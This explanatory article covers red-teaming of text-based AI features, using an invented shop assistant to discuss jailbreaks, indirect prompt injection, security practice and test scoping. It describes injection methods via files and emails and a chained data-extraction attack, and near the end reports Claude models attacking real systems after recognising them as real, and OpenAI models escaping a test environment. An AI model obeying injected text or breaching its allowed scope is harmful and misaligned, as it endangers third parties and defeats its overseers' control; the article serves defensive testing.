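# Red-teaming text-based AI features: scope, attacker model and what counts as a break

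## Security red teams and text-based AI features

Red-teaming is a form of testing in which a group of people, the red team, act as a chosen adversary against a system, with its owner's permission, to find out how it fails. Armed forces first used the method on their own plans. Security specialists then adopted it for computer networks, and AI developers now apply it to language models, the programs behind chatbots.

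A text-based AI feature is a product function in which a language model reads text and responds in text, sometimes with access to data or tools. Common examples are support assistants on shopping sites, document summarisers and email helpers. The operator is the organisation that builds the feature into its product and is responsible for it. Outsiders normally have no access to the operator's code or the model's internals, but they can type messages or leave text where the model will later read it. This text may cause the feature to promise a refund the operator never offered, disclose a customer's address, or follow an instruction that a stranger hid in a document. A red team tries to cause these failures under agreed conditions so that the operator can fix them.

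### From war games to computer networks

Accounts of the origin of the term "red team" differ. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces it to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which blue pieces stood for Prussia and red pieces for the enemy. The security outlet The CyberWire gives the same origin and adds that most Prussian soldiers wore blue. An interview in The Parallax, *Why cybersecurity’s future may be in the hands of the devil’s advocate*, instead derives the term from the Soviet Red Army and the war-gaming of the 1960s. *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024) also starts the history with American military simulations of that decade. In the United States, the practice took shape in Cold War exercises. The RAND Corporation, a research institute, ran simulations for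 the US government in which a red team played the Soviet Union and a blue team played the United States.

According to The CyberWire, the method was applied to computers as early as 1971, when the US Air Force contracted James Anderson to run "tiger teams" against Multics, a mainframe operating system. Majumdar and colleagues credit the National Security Agency with the first red teams for classified computer systems, in the 1980s, and place the tiger teams in the 1990s, so the two labels probably overlapped. They write that after the September 11 attacks in 2001, security red teams expanded beyond technical break-ins to include physical security and social engineering (tricking staff into giving away access or information).

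The US government defines a red team as a group "authorized and organized to emulate a potential adversary's attack", according to the definition reproduced in the National Security Archive's *Cyber Glossary*. Unlike criminals, the testers have permission to attack, and they have to behave as a particular opponent would rather than search for faults in general.

### Scan, penetration test and red-team exercise

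Security teams have cheaper ways to look for weaknesses, which people outside the field often confuse with red-teaming. *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is the standard account of two of them, the vulnerability scan and the penetration test.

A vulnerability scan is largely automatic. A program identifies the operating systems and applications on a network, compares them with a database of known flaws, and lists possible weaknesses, often with advice on fixing them. Scarfone and colleagues warn that the list tends to include many false alarms, and that a scanner misses dangers that appear only when several minor flaws combine.

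In a penetration test, human assessors mimic real attacks to get around a system's security features. They exploit a suspected flaw to confirm that it exists, and most tests look for combinations of flaws that give more access than any single flaw would. The assessors report throughout the planning, discovery and attack phases, and their final report describes the confirmed vulnerabilities, rates the risk and recommends repairs.

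NIST's glossary describes a *red team exercise* as a simulated attempt, under real-world conditions, to compromise an organisation's missions or business processes. The exercise assesses how well the whole organisation, including its people, can protect itself. ATO Pathways, a site that reproduces NIST's catalogue of security controls, lists email, telephone calls, personal conversation and looking over someone's shoulder among the permitted methods. It contrasts red-team exercises with penetration testing, which may take place mainly in a laboratory.

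For example, a scan of a retailer's outdated web server might report that its software version has a known flaw. A penetration tester uses the flaw to get in, finds a database password in a settings file, and documents both steps. A red team might start from a goal, such as obtaining customers' addresses unnoticed, and never touch the server because calling the help desk works better. Its report covers how far the team got and whether anyone spotted it. The two exercises overlap, since Scarfone and colleagues note that penetration tests often include social engineering too and can show how well defenders detect an attack, but a red-team exercise always begins with an adversary and that adversary's goal.

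### The shop assistant

The same retailer can serve to show what a red team faces when the target is a text-based AI feature. Suppose it runs a support assistant on its website. The shop assistant is an invented example with the following specification:

- Customers reach it through a text box.
- The retailer accepts returns within 30 days.
- Refunds above $100 need approval from a member of staff.
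- The assistant can look up orders, but only those of the signed-in customer.
- It can read files that a customer uploads, such as a receipt or a warranty leaflet.
- The software behind it holds a service key, a secret string that gives it access to the order database.

Suppose a signed-in customer types that she wants to return the boots she ordered last week. Conventional software written by the operator handles her message before the model does, and the exchange then runs in five steps.

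1. The software assembles the context, which is all the text the model reads before it answers. The system prompt comes first: the operator's standing instructions, here including the rules on returns and refunds. The conversation so far and the new message follow.
2. The software turns this text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words that the model handles as numbers. Special tokens mark where one part ends and the next begins, but they stand in the same sequence as everything else.
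3. From the whole sequence, the model calculates a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the end and repeats the step until the output is complete.
4. This first output is a request, in an agreed format, to look up the customer's orders. The software recognises the format, sends the request to the order database instead of the screen, and adds the result to the context: boots, $140, delivered six days ago.
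5. The model runs again on the longer sequence. Now the output is an answer for the screen: the boots are within the 30 days, but a refund of $140 needs staff approval.

The software also extracts the text of an uploaded file and places it in the sequence. Many features use retrieval, which means they search a collection of help pages or company documents and paste in the passages that best match the question.

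*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) studies a DeepMind chatbot whose input was a hand-written prompt followed by the dialogue so far. The paper writes such a model as p(y|x), the probability of an output y given an input x. For the shop assistant, x is the system prompt, the conversation, the text of any files and the results of any lookups, joined end to end. The operator's instructions and the material the model should only work on therefore share a single input, and models often fail to keep the two apart, as *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) observes.

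The destination of the output matters as much as the input. A wrong sentence on a screen can mislead its reader, but the same output sent to a tool can fetch a record or start an action before anyone reads it. Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft therefore distinguish "models" from "systems", in which a model is one component among databases, filters and other software. Applications built on the same model can be open to quite different attacks.

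### Jailbreaks and injections

A jailbreak is input that makes a model produce content its rules forbid. The company that trained the model usually sets these rules, and they apply in every product built on it. Suppose they forbid insults. A tester disguises a request for an insult, and a shop's AI assistant replies with one. The same person sends the request and sees the forbidden content.

In a direct prompt injection, a user types text that overrides the operator's instructions. For example, the retailer's system prompt might restrict the assistant to shopping questions, and a customer's message might get it to write a pancake recipe. This is not a jailbreak, because the message overrides only the retailer's instruction, and no developer forbids recipes.

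In indirect prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions in a document, page or message that the model reads while serving someone else. Suppose a customer finds a warranty leaflet online and uploads it to a shop's AI assistant. The leaflet's author has added a line telling any AI system to end its answers with the word "marmalade". When the customer asks how long the warranty lasts, the assistant answers "two years, marmalade". The instruction entered the model's context with the file, so the author changed the customer's answer without ever opening the chat.

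Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft describe a harmful version. A scammer emails someone who uses an AI assistant to summarise incoming mail, and hides an instruction in the message so that the summary contains a malicious link. They call this a cross-prompt injection attack, which is another name for indirect prompt injection.

Practitioners do not always distinguish prompt injection from jailbreaking, and a single message can be both. In one of Microsoft's operations, testers overlaid written instructions on an image to get a model to produce content that it refused to produce when asked in plain text. Bullwinkel and colleagues list the technique as prompt injection and describe the outcome as a jailbreak. It helps to ask separately whose rules the output violated and where the offending text entered.

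### How the term reached language models

Microsoft set up its AI Red Team in 2018, four years before ChatGPT. Bullwinkel and colleagues recall that it began with traditional security flaws and with evasion attacks, in which someone alters an input so a machine-learning classifier mislabels it. In 2021 the team still worked mainly on application security. Its scope grew once Microsoft began connecting language models to other software, starting with Bing Chat in February 2023. By October 2024 the team had carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 products.

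Two 2022 research papers used "red team" in a different sense. In the one by Perez and colleagues, the red team was a language model. It wrote test questions for a target chatbot, and a classifier, a smaller model trained to recognise offensive text, flagged the offensive replies. Half a million questions generated from one simple prompt produced 18,444 offensive replies, or 3.7%. When the researchers trained the question-writing model to provoke such replies, the share rose above 40%, but the questions became repetitive, with 78% containing the word "invisible". The researchers presented the method as a complement to human testers, whose work is slow and expensive.

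Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, recruited 324 US crowdworkers to hold open-ended conversations with an AI assistant and "make the AI behave badly". At each turn, the workers chose the more harmful of two possible replies, and at the end they rated their own success from 0 to 4. The researchers deliberately left "harmful" undefined. They published 38,961 attacks, about 80% of which came from roughly 50 people. Models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that rewards the replies people prefer, became harder to attack as they grew larger. The other types of model in the study showed no such trend.

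Both studies targeted chatbots with no order database behind them and no organisation to break into. An attack succeeded if the chatbot produced undesirable text. Ganguli and colleagues define red teaming as probing a language model for harmful outputs and then updating the model to avoid them. This definition adds a repair step and omits the particular adversary that a security red team would imitate.

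This newer sense reached the public in August 2023 at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas. Mislove (2023) calls the event the first public assessment of its kind in a White House account, *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks*. AI Village, SeedAI and Humane Intelligence organised it, and leading AI companies supplied the models. The Business Wire press release *More Than 2200 Participants Exchange More Than 165000 Messages* reports 164,208 messages in 17,469 conversations, or about nine per conversation, across 21 challenges in two and a half days.

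Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) examined the event in *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean?* (2023). Participants had tried to get eight models to, for example, confidently give a wrong answer to a mathematics problem or reveal a fake credit card number. CSET reported that some experts consider such "prompt hacking" closer to boundary or stress testing of software than to traditional cyber red-teaming. A stress test pushes inputs to extremes and records where the software fails, whether or not anyone would benefit from the failure. The mathematics challenge fits that description well. The credit card challenge is nearer to security work because it involves a secret that an attacker would want.

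After the following year's conference, CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024) nonetheless found that "AI red-teaming" had become shorthand for adversarial testing through prompts. The second public exercise was also stricter than the first. Participants reported flaws in a single model and had to show that their input was statistically likely to cause the flaw, defined as a significant departure from the model's published documentation. However, CSET (2025) reports that participants at a December 2024 workshop acknowledged that the field still had no best practices.

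Whether AI red-teaming belongs to security is still disputed, and parts of the shop assistant fit each view. Its answers about returns need something like a stress test, since an ordinary customer with no bad intentions could prompt a false promise. A security red team would recognise its service key and order records as targets.

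## What carries over from security testing and what does not

A security red team hired to test the retailer's shop assistant could keep many of its usual working methods. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* that AI red teams should start from those methods. Several of these researchers work at the Software Engineering Institute, a research centre at Carnegie Mellon University that the US Department of Defense funds. They say security specialists have spent decades learning how to attack systems responsibly, and that extending this work to AI is easier, faster and cheaper than starting from nothing.

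### What transfers

A security red team writes down which adversary it will imitate, what that adversary wants, and what resources and techniques they have. The team uses this description to decide what to test, since it can't test everything. For the shop assistant, the adversary might be a customer who wants a refund for boots she has worn for three months. She has an account and a free evening but no technical training, so a team playing her would only type messages. Sinha and colleagues find that AI red teams often skip this step. They cite critics who complain that jailbreak researchers seldom ask whether an attacker could find the same content with a web search.

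Rules of engagement, which the testers and the host organisation agree before the test, also carry over. In security work, these rules legally protect testers who act in good faith, but the usage policies of leading model providers often do not, according to Sinha and colleagues. This matters to a retailer that rents its model, because the retailer's permission to attack the assistant does not bind the model's supplier.

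When the testers find a flaw, they also have a duty to demonstrate it and make a fair case for how serious it is, and the host has a duty to work with them on a repair. If the flaw affects other organisations, security specialists use coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which the finder tells those organisations privately and gives them time to act before publishing.

One AI case shows the value and limits of this procedure. Researchers found a way to make ChatGPT reveal text from its training data and notified OpenAI. Sinha and colleagues write that OpenAI patched the flaw but that Google later released models with the same one, which better coordination might have prevented. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, describe the repair more cautiously. They write that OpenAI made the attack less likely to succeed and banned it in the terms of use, but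 only after the researchers published their findings, 90 days after first notifying the company.

The last practice to borrow from security testing is sharing tools. Security testers have Kali Linux, an operating system that includes many testing programs, and Metasploit, a framework for running known exploits. These let a team repeat a test with little effort and clear away the easy flaws before looking for difficult ones. The open-source AI red-teaming tools that Sinha and colleagues surveyed were mostly research code that nobody regularly maintained, and they tested the model but not the software around it. A team's tools also limit what it can find. CSET's *AI Red-Teaming Design* gives the example of a bank that equips its testers with lockpicks, which help them test the doors but may arouse suspicion when they try to talk their way past the staff.

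### Where a language model differs

A tester who opens a database without a password knows that something has failed, because the access rules specify who may enter. The retailer's rules are much less complete about what the shop assistant should answer. They set a 30-day limit on returns but don't cover boots delayed three weeks by a postal strike, and nobody could write down the right answer to every possible message. Testers therefore need judgement to decide what counts as a failure.

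The cause of a failure is also harder to find. Most conventional flaws come from an isolated mistake, such as a wrong access setting, that a programmer can usually trace in the source code. A model's developer can often see only that a certain input produced a certain output. Sinha and colleagues point out that the contrast is not absolute, since closed-source software is just as opaque to outsiders.

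Answers also vary between runs, because the software picks each token according to probabilities. A conventional exploit usually works every time on the same version of a program, so one demonstration is enough. But if the assistant promises a forbidden refund once, the tester still has to find out how often it does so. For this reason, Sinha and colleagues recommend that security teams include randomised testing and changing conditions in their engagements.

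Security teams have mainly counted harm to the organisation that hired them, such as lost money or a damaged reputation. A text-based feature can also harm the person who uses it. If a retailer's assistant wrongly tells a customer that she has 60 days to return her boots, she may miss the real deadline. A chatbot that people consult about their mental health can do far more harm. An assistant can also put third parties at risk by disclosing their addresses. A report that lists only the organisation's losses would miss these harms. The difference from conventional security is partly one of degree, since the theft of a customer database hurts customers as well.

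Red-teaming can harm the testers. Sinha and colleagues compare them to content moderators, who read disturbing material for a living, and advise security red teams to limit testers' exposure to such material and provide recovery services. A team that spends weeks drawing abuse out of a general chatbot may need these services, though a team testing a chatbot for handling returns seldom will.

Finally, the work calls for different skills. Breaking into a network takes knowledge of operating systems and protocols, whereas an attack on a language model may depend on tone, a pretext or a change of language. Some researchers in the survey by Feffer and colleagues got past a model's safeguards by writing in languages that were rare in its training data. Yet Majumdar and colleagues report that most testing takes place only in English and that most employees who do it know little about linguistics,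 law or history. Knowing the subject is as important as knowing the language. A specialist in consumer law may notice a wrong statement about refunds that a skilled hacker would accept. For more dangerous subjects, Sinha and colleagues suggest bringing in psychologists, chemists or virologists.

### Flaws without a complete fix

Programmers can often fix a conventional flaw with a small code change, but for many well-known weaknesses of AI models, nobody has found such a fix. Sinha and colleagues point to adversarial examples, the slightly altered images that attackers use in evasion attacks on classifiers. Researchers have studied them for more than a decade with little progress. Prompt injection is similarly hard to fix. The retailer can add a sentence to the system prompt about ignoring instructions in files, but the model reads that sentence in the same sequence as the files.

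Security specialists already live with a few flaws of this kind. One is Spectre, a class of vulnerabilities in modern processors. To save time, a processor guesses which instructions a program will need next and executes them early. If the guess is wrong, it discards the results, but traces remain in its cache, a small, fast memory. An attacker can provoke wrong guesses that make the processor read secret data, then work out the secret by timing later memory reads. Manufacturers cannot remove the guessing without losing much of the processor's speed.

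The other example is the Border Gateway Protocol, which the networks that make up the internet use to announce which addresses they can reach. The basic protocol has no way to check these announcements, so a network that falsely announces a bank's addresses can draw the bank's traffic to itself. The protocol is insecure by design, but the internet depends on it too heavily for anyone to replace it.

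In both cases, the industry patches known exploits, adds safeguards that make attacks take more effort, and layers several defences. The retailer could likewise filter out known attack texts and limit how many messages an account may send in an hour. It could also have conventional software check that staff have approved every refund above $100, whatever the model outputs. This check would stop an unauthorised payment even if an attacker had completely fooled the model, but the assistant could still promise one. Sinha and colleagues argue more generally that, with proper controls, engineers can build a secure system from insecure components.

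Engineers understand how Spectre works and can say which operations are exposed to it, but a language model's failures are much harder to predict. The two examples show that people can manage a permanent flaw, but they are weak evidence of how well operators will manage this one.

A flaw that stays unpatched also complicates record-keeping. Security specialists keep two public catalogues. Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) lists types of mistake, such as a failure to check input, and Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) numbers each flaw found in a particular product. Sinha and colleagues propose the same division for AI, with an unpatchable weakness recorded as a class and each specific way of exploiting it as a separate vulnerability.

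For the shop assistant, the class would be indirect prompt injection. One instance might be that the author of an uploaded leaflet can trigger a search of the customer's orders. The retailer can fix this instance by switching off order lookups while the model reads a file. But the class remains open, and the next tester may find that a leaflet can still change what the assistant says about the warranty. Recording the class and the instance as separate entries makes it clear that the repair fixed only the instance.

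The proposal gives no rule for telling one instance from another. If every new wording counted as a vulnerability, the list would never end, because rewording an attack takes almost no effort. A more practical rule would define an instance by who wrote the text, where it entered and what it caused.

Disclosure practices also need adjusting. A finder normally publishes a flaw once a repair is available, but some flaws may never be repaired. Sinha and colleagues expect longer waiting periods and more parties to consult, especially for models that anyone can download, because the developer cannot repair copies that other people already hold.

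### What the two fields had published

Few published accounts combine expertise in AI and cyber red-teaming. Sinha and colleagues chart which stages of an engagement appear in 99 papers on AI red-teaming and 69 on cyber red-teaming, which much the same group had compared in an earlier review. An engagement normally begins with agreement on goals and rules. The team then scans the system, analyses its possible weaknesses and exploits some of them.

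All 99 AI papers describe exploiting an AI component. None reports the opening agreement, the scan, the analysis of weaknesses or the exploitation of conventional software. The 69 cyber papers cover more of the stages, but none describes an attack on an AI component. So none of the 168 papers reports a team attacking both a model and the software around it, which a test of the shop assistant would have to do.

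Papers are an imperfect guide to practice, because researchers who study jailbreaks have little reason to describe contracts or network scans, and companies keep many of their tests private. Microsoft, whose red team works on whole products, advises others to look for long-known application security weaknesses as well as new ones.

Feffer and colleagues had already examined AI red-teaming more closely. They gathered public reports on six exercises: Microsoft's test of Bing Chat, OpenAI's test of GPT-4, DeepMind's test of Gopher, Anthropic's tests of two versions of Claude, and the public event at DEF CON in 2023. They sorted 104 research papers by method and type of harm. They call a harm "dissentive" if people may disagree about what it is and how serious it is, as with hate speech, and "consentive" if everyone would reject the output, as with leaked private data.

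| Method | Dissentive | Consentive | Both | Neither | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People write and judge the tests by hand | 15 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 20 |
| People work with AI that writes or judges tests | 23 | 7 | 10 | 2 | 42 |
| A program alters a prompt until the model fails | 12 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 14 |
| An attack aims at one specific part, such as a training step | 19 | 7 | 2 | 0 | 28 |
| Total | 69 | 19 | 14 | 2 | 104 |

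Feffer and colleagues found that two thirds of the papers they reviewed dealt only with contested harms, and they consider this effort misplaced. Part of the imbalance probably comes from their search terms, which included "jailbreak", because papers on jailbreaks mostly concern forbidden content. Even so, an operator worried about leaked customer records would have found relevant work in only about a third of the papers.

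The six exercises had little in common. Some organisations tested once, and others returned repeatedly to the areas where early results looked worst. Crowdworkers and visitors to live events had roughly 30 to 50 minutes per task, while two of the reports mention six or seven months of testing before release. Testers with little time tended to stay with the harms that were easiest to provoke. Only three reports gave specific examples of harmful output, and none gave the full cost. No developer withheld its model because of the findings. Every exercise nonetheless exposed harmful behaviour that more systematic tests seemed to have missed.

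These findings are why Feffer and colleagues use the phrase "security theater", which refers to visible precautions that reassure people without making them much safer. They are criticizing the presentation of red-teaming as the answer to every risk, not red-teaming itself, and they accept that companies may do effective work in private. Their main example is President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which mentions red-teaming eight times but does not specify who should take part, which risks the tests can catch or how testers should report them. Companies made similar complaints in comments to NIST. Google called "red-teaming" a confusing catch-all, and even firms with experience of it asked for guidance.

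As a remedy, Feffer and colleagues offer a list of questions to ask before, during and after an exercise. At a minimum, they want each report to state the resources the team used, whether it met goals set in advance, what the developer did about the findings, and which other evaluations the system underwent.

Some circumstances have changed since then. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025. *AI Red Teaming*, from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, treats the practice as part of the testing and evaluation that software engineers have used for more than four decades. Microsoft has published lessons from far more product tests than the six earlier reports covered. But in 2025 Sinha and colleagues still found vaguely defined adversaries, inconsistent disclosure and immature tools, and CSET's *How to Improve AI Red-Teaming* still called the definition of red-teaming "fuzzier"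 in AI than in cybersecurity.

### The dispute over where AI red-teaming belongs

Sinha and colleagues treat AI red-teaming as a branch of cyber red-teaming, much as earlier security teams took on the internet, cloud services and connected household devices. Their best argument is that attackers take the easiest route, whether it runs through a model or through ordinary code. Some flaws also exist only when the two are combined. Suppose the shop assistant's model occasionally produces a request for another customer's order. This leaks an address only if the software fails to check the request against the signed-in account, so a team that tested only the model or only the software could miss the danger.

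Others want separate institutions for AI, including dedicated disclosure centres and bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. Peterson (2025) writes in *AI Red Teaming* that models behave unpredictably and respond to subtle manipulation, so standard testing has difficulty detecting the risks. She works in marketing at TrojAI, which sells AI security, so she has a commercial interest in treating it as different. Majumdar and colleagues make a stronger case. They explain that a failure in one model may carry over to others, and that several organisations may have a part in fixing it. They support centres that route reports by subject, so that Meta, for example, could subscribe to every report tagged "Llama 3.3". Such a centre might have warned Google about the flaw in ChatGPT.

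Sinha and colleagues reply that AI vulnerabilities do not differ in kind from those of other software, even if AI systems do, and that existing disclosure procedures can accommodate them. They are not neutral either, since the Software Engineering Institute published a guide to coordinated disclosure in 2017. Their reply is convincing for the shop assistant's service key and order records, because thieves want these and security teams know how to imitate thieves. It is weaker for a false statement about returns that an honest customer receives by accident, because there is no adversary to imitate and a bug bounty designed around exploits and patches does not obviously cover it.

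A third position holds that both are too narrow. Majumdar and colleagues describe red-teaming as an exercise in critical thinking, and they point to the US Army's school at Fort Leavenworth, which taught officers to challenge the assumptions in their own side's plans. They argue that AI companies mostly test finished models for flaws, although the important mistakes may have been made before anyone wrote code. They would keep model testing but add broader red-teaming of the whole system at seven stages, from the first idea to its retirement. At the first stage, the retailer's red team would ask whether handling returns needs a language model at all. A web form with a date field could apply the 30-day rule with no risk of a made-up policy. *Red Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025) also considers how the public could take part, so that the concerns of affected communities shape the tests.

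But a practice that covers every decision from conception to retirement is hard to distinguish from risk management in general. It is also open to the criticism Feffer and colleagues made of the executive order, that the term becomes too broad to be useful as guidance. They would use audits and impact assessments alongside red-teaming to cover what it misses. Majumdar and colleagues concede that security practices may not transfer well to systems that behave probabilistically and depend so much on their social setting. Their point about timing still holds. A red team that first sees the shop assistant a week before launch can report that it invents refund policies, but by then the retailer has already paid for it and is unlikely to go back to a web form.

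## Setting the scope and the rules of a test

Before anyone attacks the shop assistant, the retailer and the red team have to agree on the scope and the rules of engagement. The scope is the written statement of which components, channels, accounts and harms the test covers. The rules of engagement set out what the testers may do, when they must stop and how they report. The retailer and the red team must first decide whether to test the language model by itself or the whole feature that customers use.

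### Model or whole feature

To test the model alone, the team sends text straight to it, without the retailer's system prompt, filters or order database. This test is easy to repeat, and its results are relevant to every product built on the same model. It suits questions about the model developer's rules, such as how easily a jailbreak produces insults. But it can't show whether the assistant misstates the return period, because the 30-day rule appears only in the system prompt.

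A test of the whole feature is closer to what a real customer could do, but its results are harder to interpret. A refusal may come from the model, from a filter on incoming messages, or from website code that held back the answer. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) describes this problem for researchers who test commercial systems from outside. A red team that works for the operator can ask for the logs to look for the source of a refusal.

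The same model can be safe in one product and dangerous in another. Bullwinkel and colleagues compare a creative writing assistant with a tool that summarises patient records. An invented detail does no harm in a short story, but in a medical summary it could lead a doctor to the wrong treatment. The risk also depends on what data the product can access. Suppose the retailer also used the shop assistant's model to draft product descriptions for an employee to edit. An instruction hidden in a manufacturer's brochure might spoil a draft, but it couldn't make the model retrieve an order record, because this product has no lookup tool.

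Replacing the model can change the risks even if the rest of the product stays the same. Larger models can often read instructions written in base64, an encoding that turns data into a string of ordinary characters, but small models often can't, so testing a small model with them is probably a waste of time. In Microsoft's tests of its Phi-3 models, the larger ones generally followed users' instructions better, which may also make them easier to jailbreak. A retailer that moves to a larger model therefore can't rely on its old test results.

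The team needs to test the whole shop assistant, since the order records and the service key are outside the model. A few days of testing the model alone can still help the team decide which attacks to try on the full product.

### Microsoft's scheme for describing an attack

Microsoft's red team uses a common set of headings to describe the attacks and failures it studies. It illustrates them with the scammer's email from the first section.

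| Heading | What it records | Email summariser |
|---|---|---|
| System | The model or product under test | An assistant that summarises a user's emails |
| Actor | The person the testers imitate | A scammer who can send the user an email |
| Tactics, techniques and procedures | The stages of the attack, the methods, and the steps needed to repeat it | The scammer hides an instruction in an email, which the model reads while summarising |
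| Weakness | The flaw that makes the attack possible | Models often fail to separate instructions from the material they are working on |
| Impact | The harm that follows | The summary contains a malicious link, and a user who clicks it may lose data or install malware |

Where possible, the team takes the names of tactics and techniques from ATT&CK and ATLAS, two public catalogues of attackers' methods maintained by the research organisation MITRE. ATLAS covers attacks on AI. Shared names help other teams recognise a finding and repeat the test.

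The actor can be an ordinary user as well as an attacker. In one operation, Microsoft's testers played people in distress to see how a chatbot would respond to them. Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful content is probably worse when an ordinary user triggers it by accident than when someone deliberately attacks the model to get it. The test of the shop assistant should therefore include an honest customer with a late return as well as a cheat.

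Microsoft's red team only identifies risks, and the product teams develop the fixes. The scheme has no heading for how often an attack works or how serious its impact is, so the retailer would have to add both. Bullwinkel and colleagues expect this kind of adaptation and encourage other teams to use only the parts they need.

### Starting from the impact

Although impact comes last in the scheme, Bullwinkel and colleagues advise teams to choose it first and then work backwards to the ways an adversary could cause it. They think this order is more likely to produce findings that matter outside the test.

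For example, the retailer might start with the risk that a stranger could get a customer's home address. The address is in the order record, and the team asks how it could leak. The lookup might return a record without checking which customer has signed in. If a customer's address is already in the context, an instruction hidden in a file she uploads might make the assistant send the address to someone else. The stranger might also find stored conversations on a poorly protected server, without using the assistant. The scope therefore has to include the lookup, the file reader and the conversation store. A team that started with a list of known jailbreaks could spend its time making the assistant swear, which would embarrass the retailer but wouldn't expose any customer's address.

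Sinha and colleagues advise security teams to estimate, before an engagement, how valuable each asset is and how likely someone is to exploit it. These estimates help the retailer choose which possible impacts to focus on. Bullwinkel and colleagues admit that harms are often difficult to anticipate, so it makes sense to leave a day or two for open-ended testing.

### Why ordinary software belongs in scope

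Microsoft's advice draws on more than 80 red-teaming operations, on products ranging from bare models offered through a cloud service to complete applications, including plugins and copilots (Microsoft's AI assistants). The team increasingly tests for harmful content, but it still looks for ways to steal data, expose credentials and run code on a company's servers.

In one operation, testers found a flaw outside the model in a product that used generative AI to process videos. The product relied on an outdated version of FFmpeg, a widely used program for converting video and audio. The testers scanned the services behind the application, then uploaded a specially prepared playlist, a small text file that lists where a video's segments are stored. Such a file could make the outdated program send requests to addresses chosen by the person who wrote it. Because these requests came from inside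 the service's own network, they could reach resources closed to outsiders and potentially give an attacker greater privileges. Security specialists call this server-side request forgery, and it has its own entry in the CWE catalogue. The product's engineers updated FFmpeg and moved it to an isolated environment with no network access.

The shop assistant accepts receipts and leaflets rather than video, but a program still has to extract their text before the model can read it. An outdated version of that program could expose the retailer's network even if the model resists manipulation well.

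A feature that handles only typed text can still leak data through ordinary software. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite a flaw that Weiss and colleagues found in GPT-4 and Microsoft Copilot. An eavesdropper who observed the encrypted traffic could infer the lengths of the tokens in an answer and use them to reconstruct the text. The flaw was in how the service transmitted its answers, so changing the model would not have helped.

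Other attacks need both the model and the software around it. In one Microsoft operation, testers discovered the names of internal functions by writing prompts in a language rare in the model's training data. They then used indirect prompt injection to make the model write a script that called these functions and, when run, extracted private user data. A team allowed to test only the model would have had to stop at the script, without learning what it could do.

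### A one-page scope for the shop assistant

The retailer wants to know whether a customer, or the author of a file that a customer uploads, can make the assistant promise a refund against policy, disclose another customer's order or reveal the service key. Its agreement with the red team might contain these terms:

- Period and version: The test lasts ten working days. It uses a private copy of the assistant with the same model, system prompt, filters and software as the live site. The retailer tells the team about any change.
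- Assets: The team may target the order records, the service key, the system prompt and the refund process. It may attack the model, the upload page, the program that extracts text from files, the order lookup, the conversation store and the check for staff approval.
- Input channels: The testers may use the chat box, uploaded files and the delivery notes that customers add to their orders. The lookup copies these notes into the context.
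- Test accounts: The database contains four invented customers, with orders on both sides of the 30-day and $100 limits. The testers can sign in as two of them. The other two are targets.
- Canaries: The retailer plants harmless, unique strings as fake secrets in the system prompt, in a dummy service key that opens nothing, and in both target customers' addresses. Each place has a different string. The testers don't see the list, and a program searches every output for the strings.
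- Excluded targets: The testers leave alone the live site, real customers, staff, the payment company, the parcel carrier and the model supplier's own systems. They don't flood the assistant with traffic.
- Stop conditions: The testers stop if they see data that may belong to a real person, if a message or payment leaves the test system, or if their traffic reaches an excluded target. They phone the retailer's contact at once and resume only with her written agreement.
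- Logging: For every attempt, successful or not, the software records the time, account, full context, model version, settings, tool requests and output. It also records which component blocked an attempt. Only the test team and two named engineers can read the logs.
- Care for testers: The team leader explains in advance which disturbing subjects may come up. Anyone may leave a task without giving a reason, and the retailer pays for counselling if a tester needs it.
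- Reporting: The team reports an exposed key or customer record the same day. The final report lists all other findings, with the steps needed to repeat them.

Using a different canary in each place lets the retailer tell where a leak came from. The testers don't know the strings because, if one typed a canary into the chat, the assistant might repeat it and produce a false alarm. Customers write the delivery notes, which makes the notes an input channel, but this is easy to overlook because they reach the model through the retailer's own database.

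The rule about real people's data follows the duties that Longpre and colleagues set out for researchers. If a flaw exposes someone else's data, the researcher should stop testing, report the flaw immediately and delete every copy of the data. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend letting testers disengage from disturbing material when they need to.

These terms also limit what the test can show. A private copy protects customers, but it may lack the old or badly formatted records that cause problems on the live site. With staff excluded, the team can't find out whether an employee would approve a refund simply because the assistant had recommended it. The final report should mention both gaps.

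### Enforcing the scope

Testers also need technical barriers. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude models had broken into real systems, affecting three organisations. The models' task was to find hidden data in a simulated network. They were told that they had no internet access but were given no limits on where to search, and a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner had left the connection open. In four runs, the invented target shared its name with a real company's website, which the model then attacked. Anthropic believes that a clear list of systems in and out of scope would probably have kept the models off the internet. But in all four of those runs, the model eventually wrote in its reasoning that the target was real and continued the attack, so an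 instruction alone might not have been enough. Blocking the connection would have prevented all six break-ins. Isolation can also fail. Earlier that month, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a closed test environment through a previously unknown flaw. The retailer should therefore block connections to everything outside the scope, check the block before the test starts and monitor traffic while it runs.

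### Permission from the model's supplier

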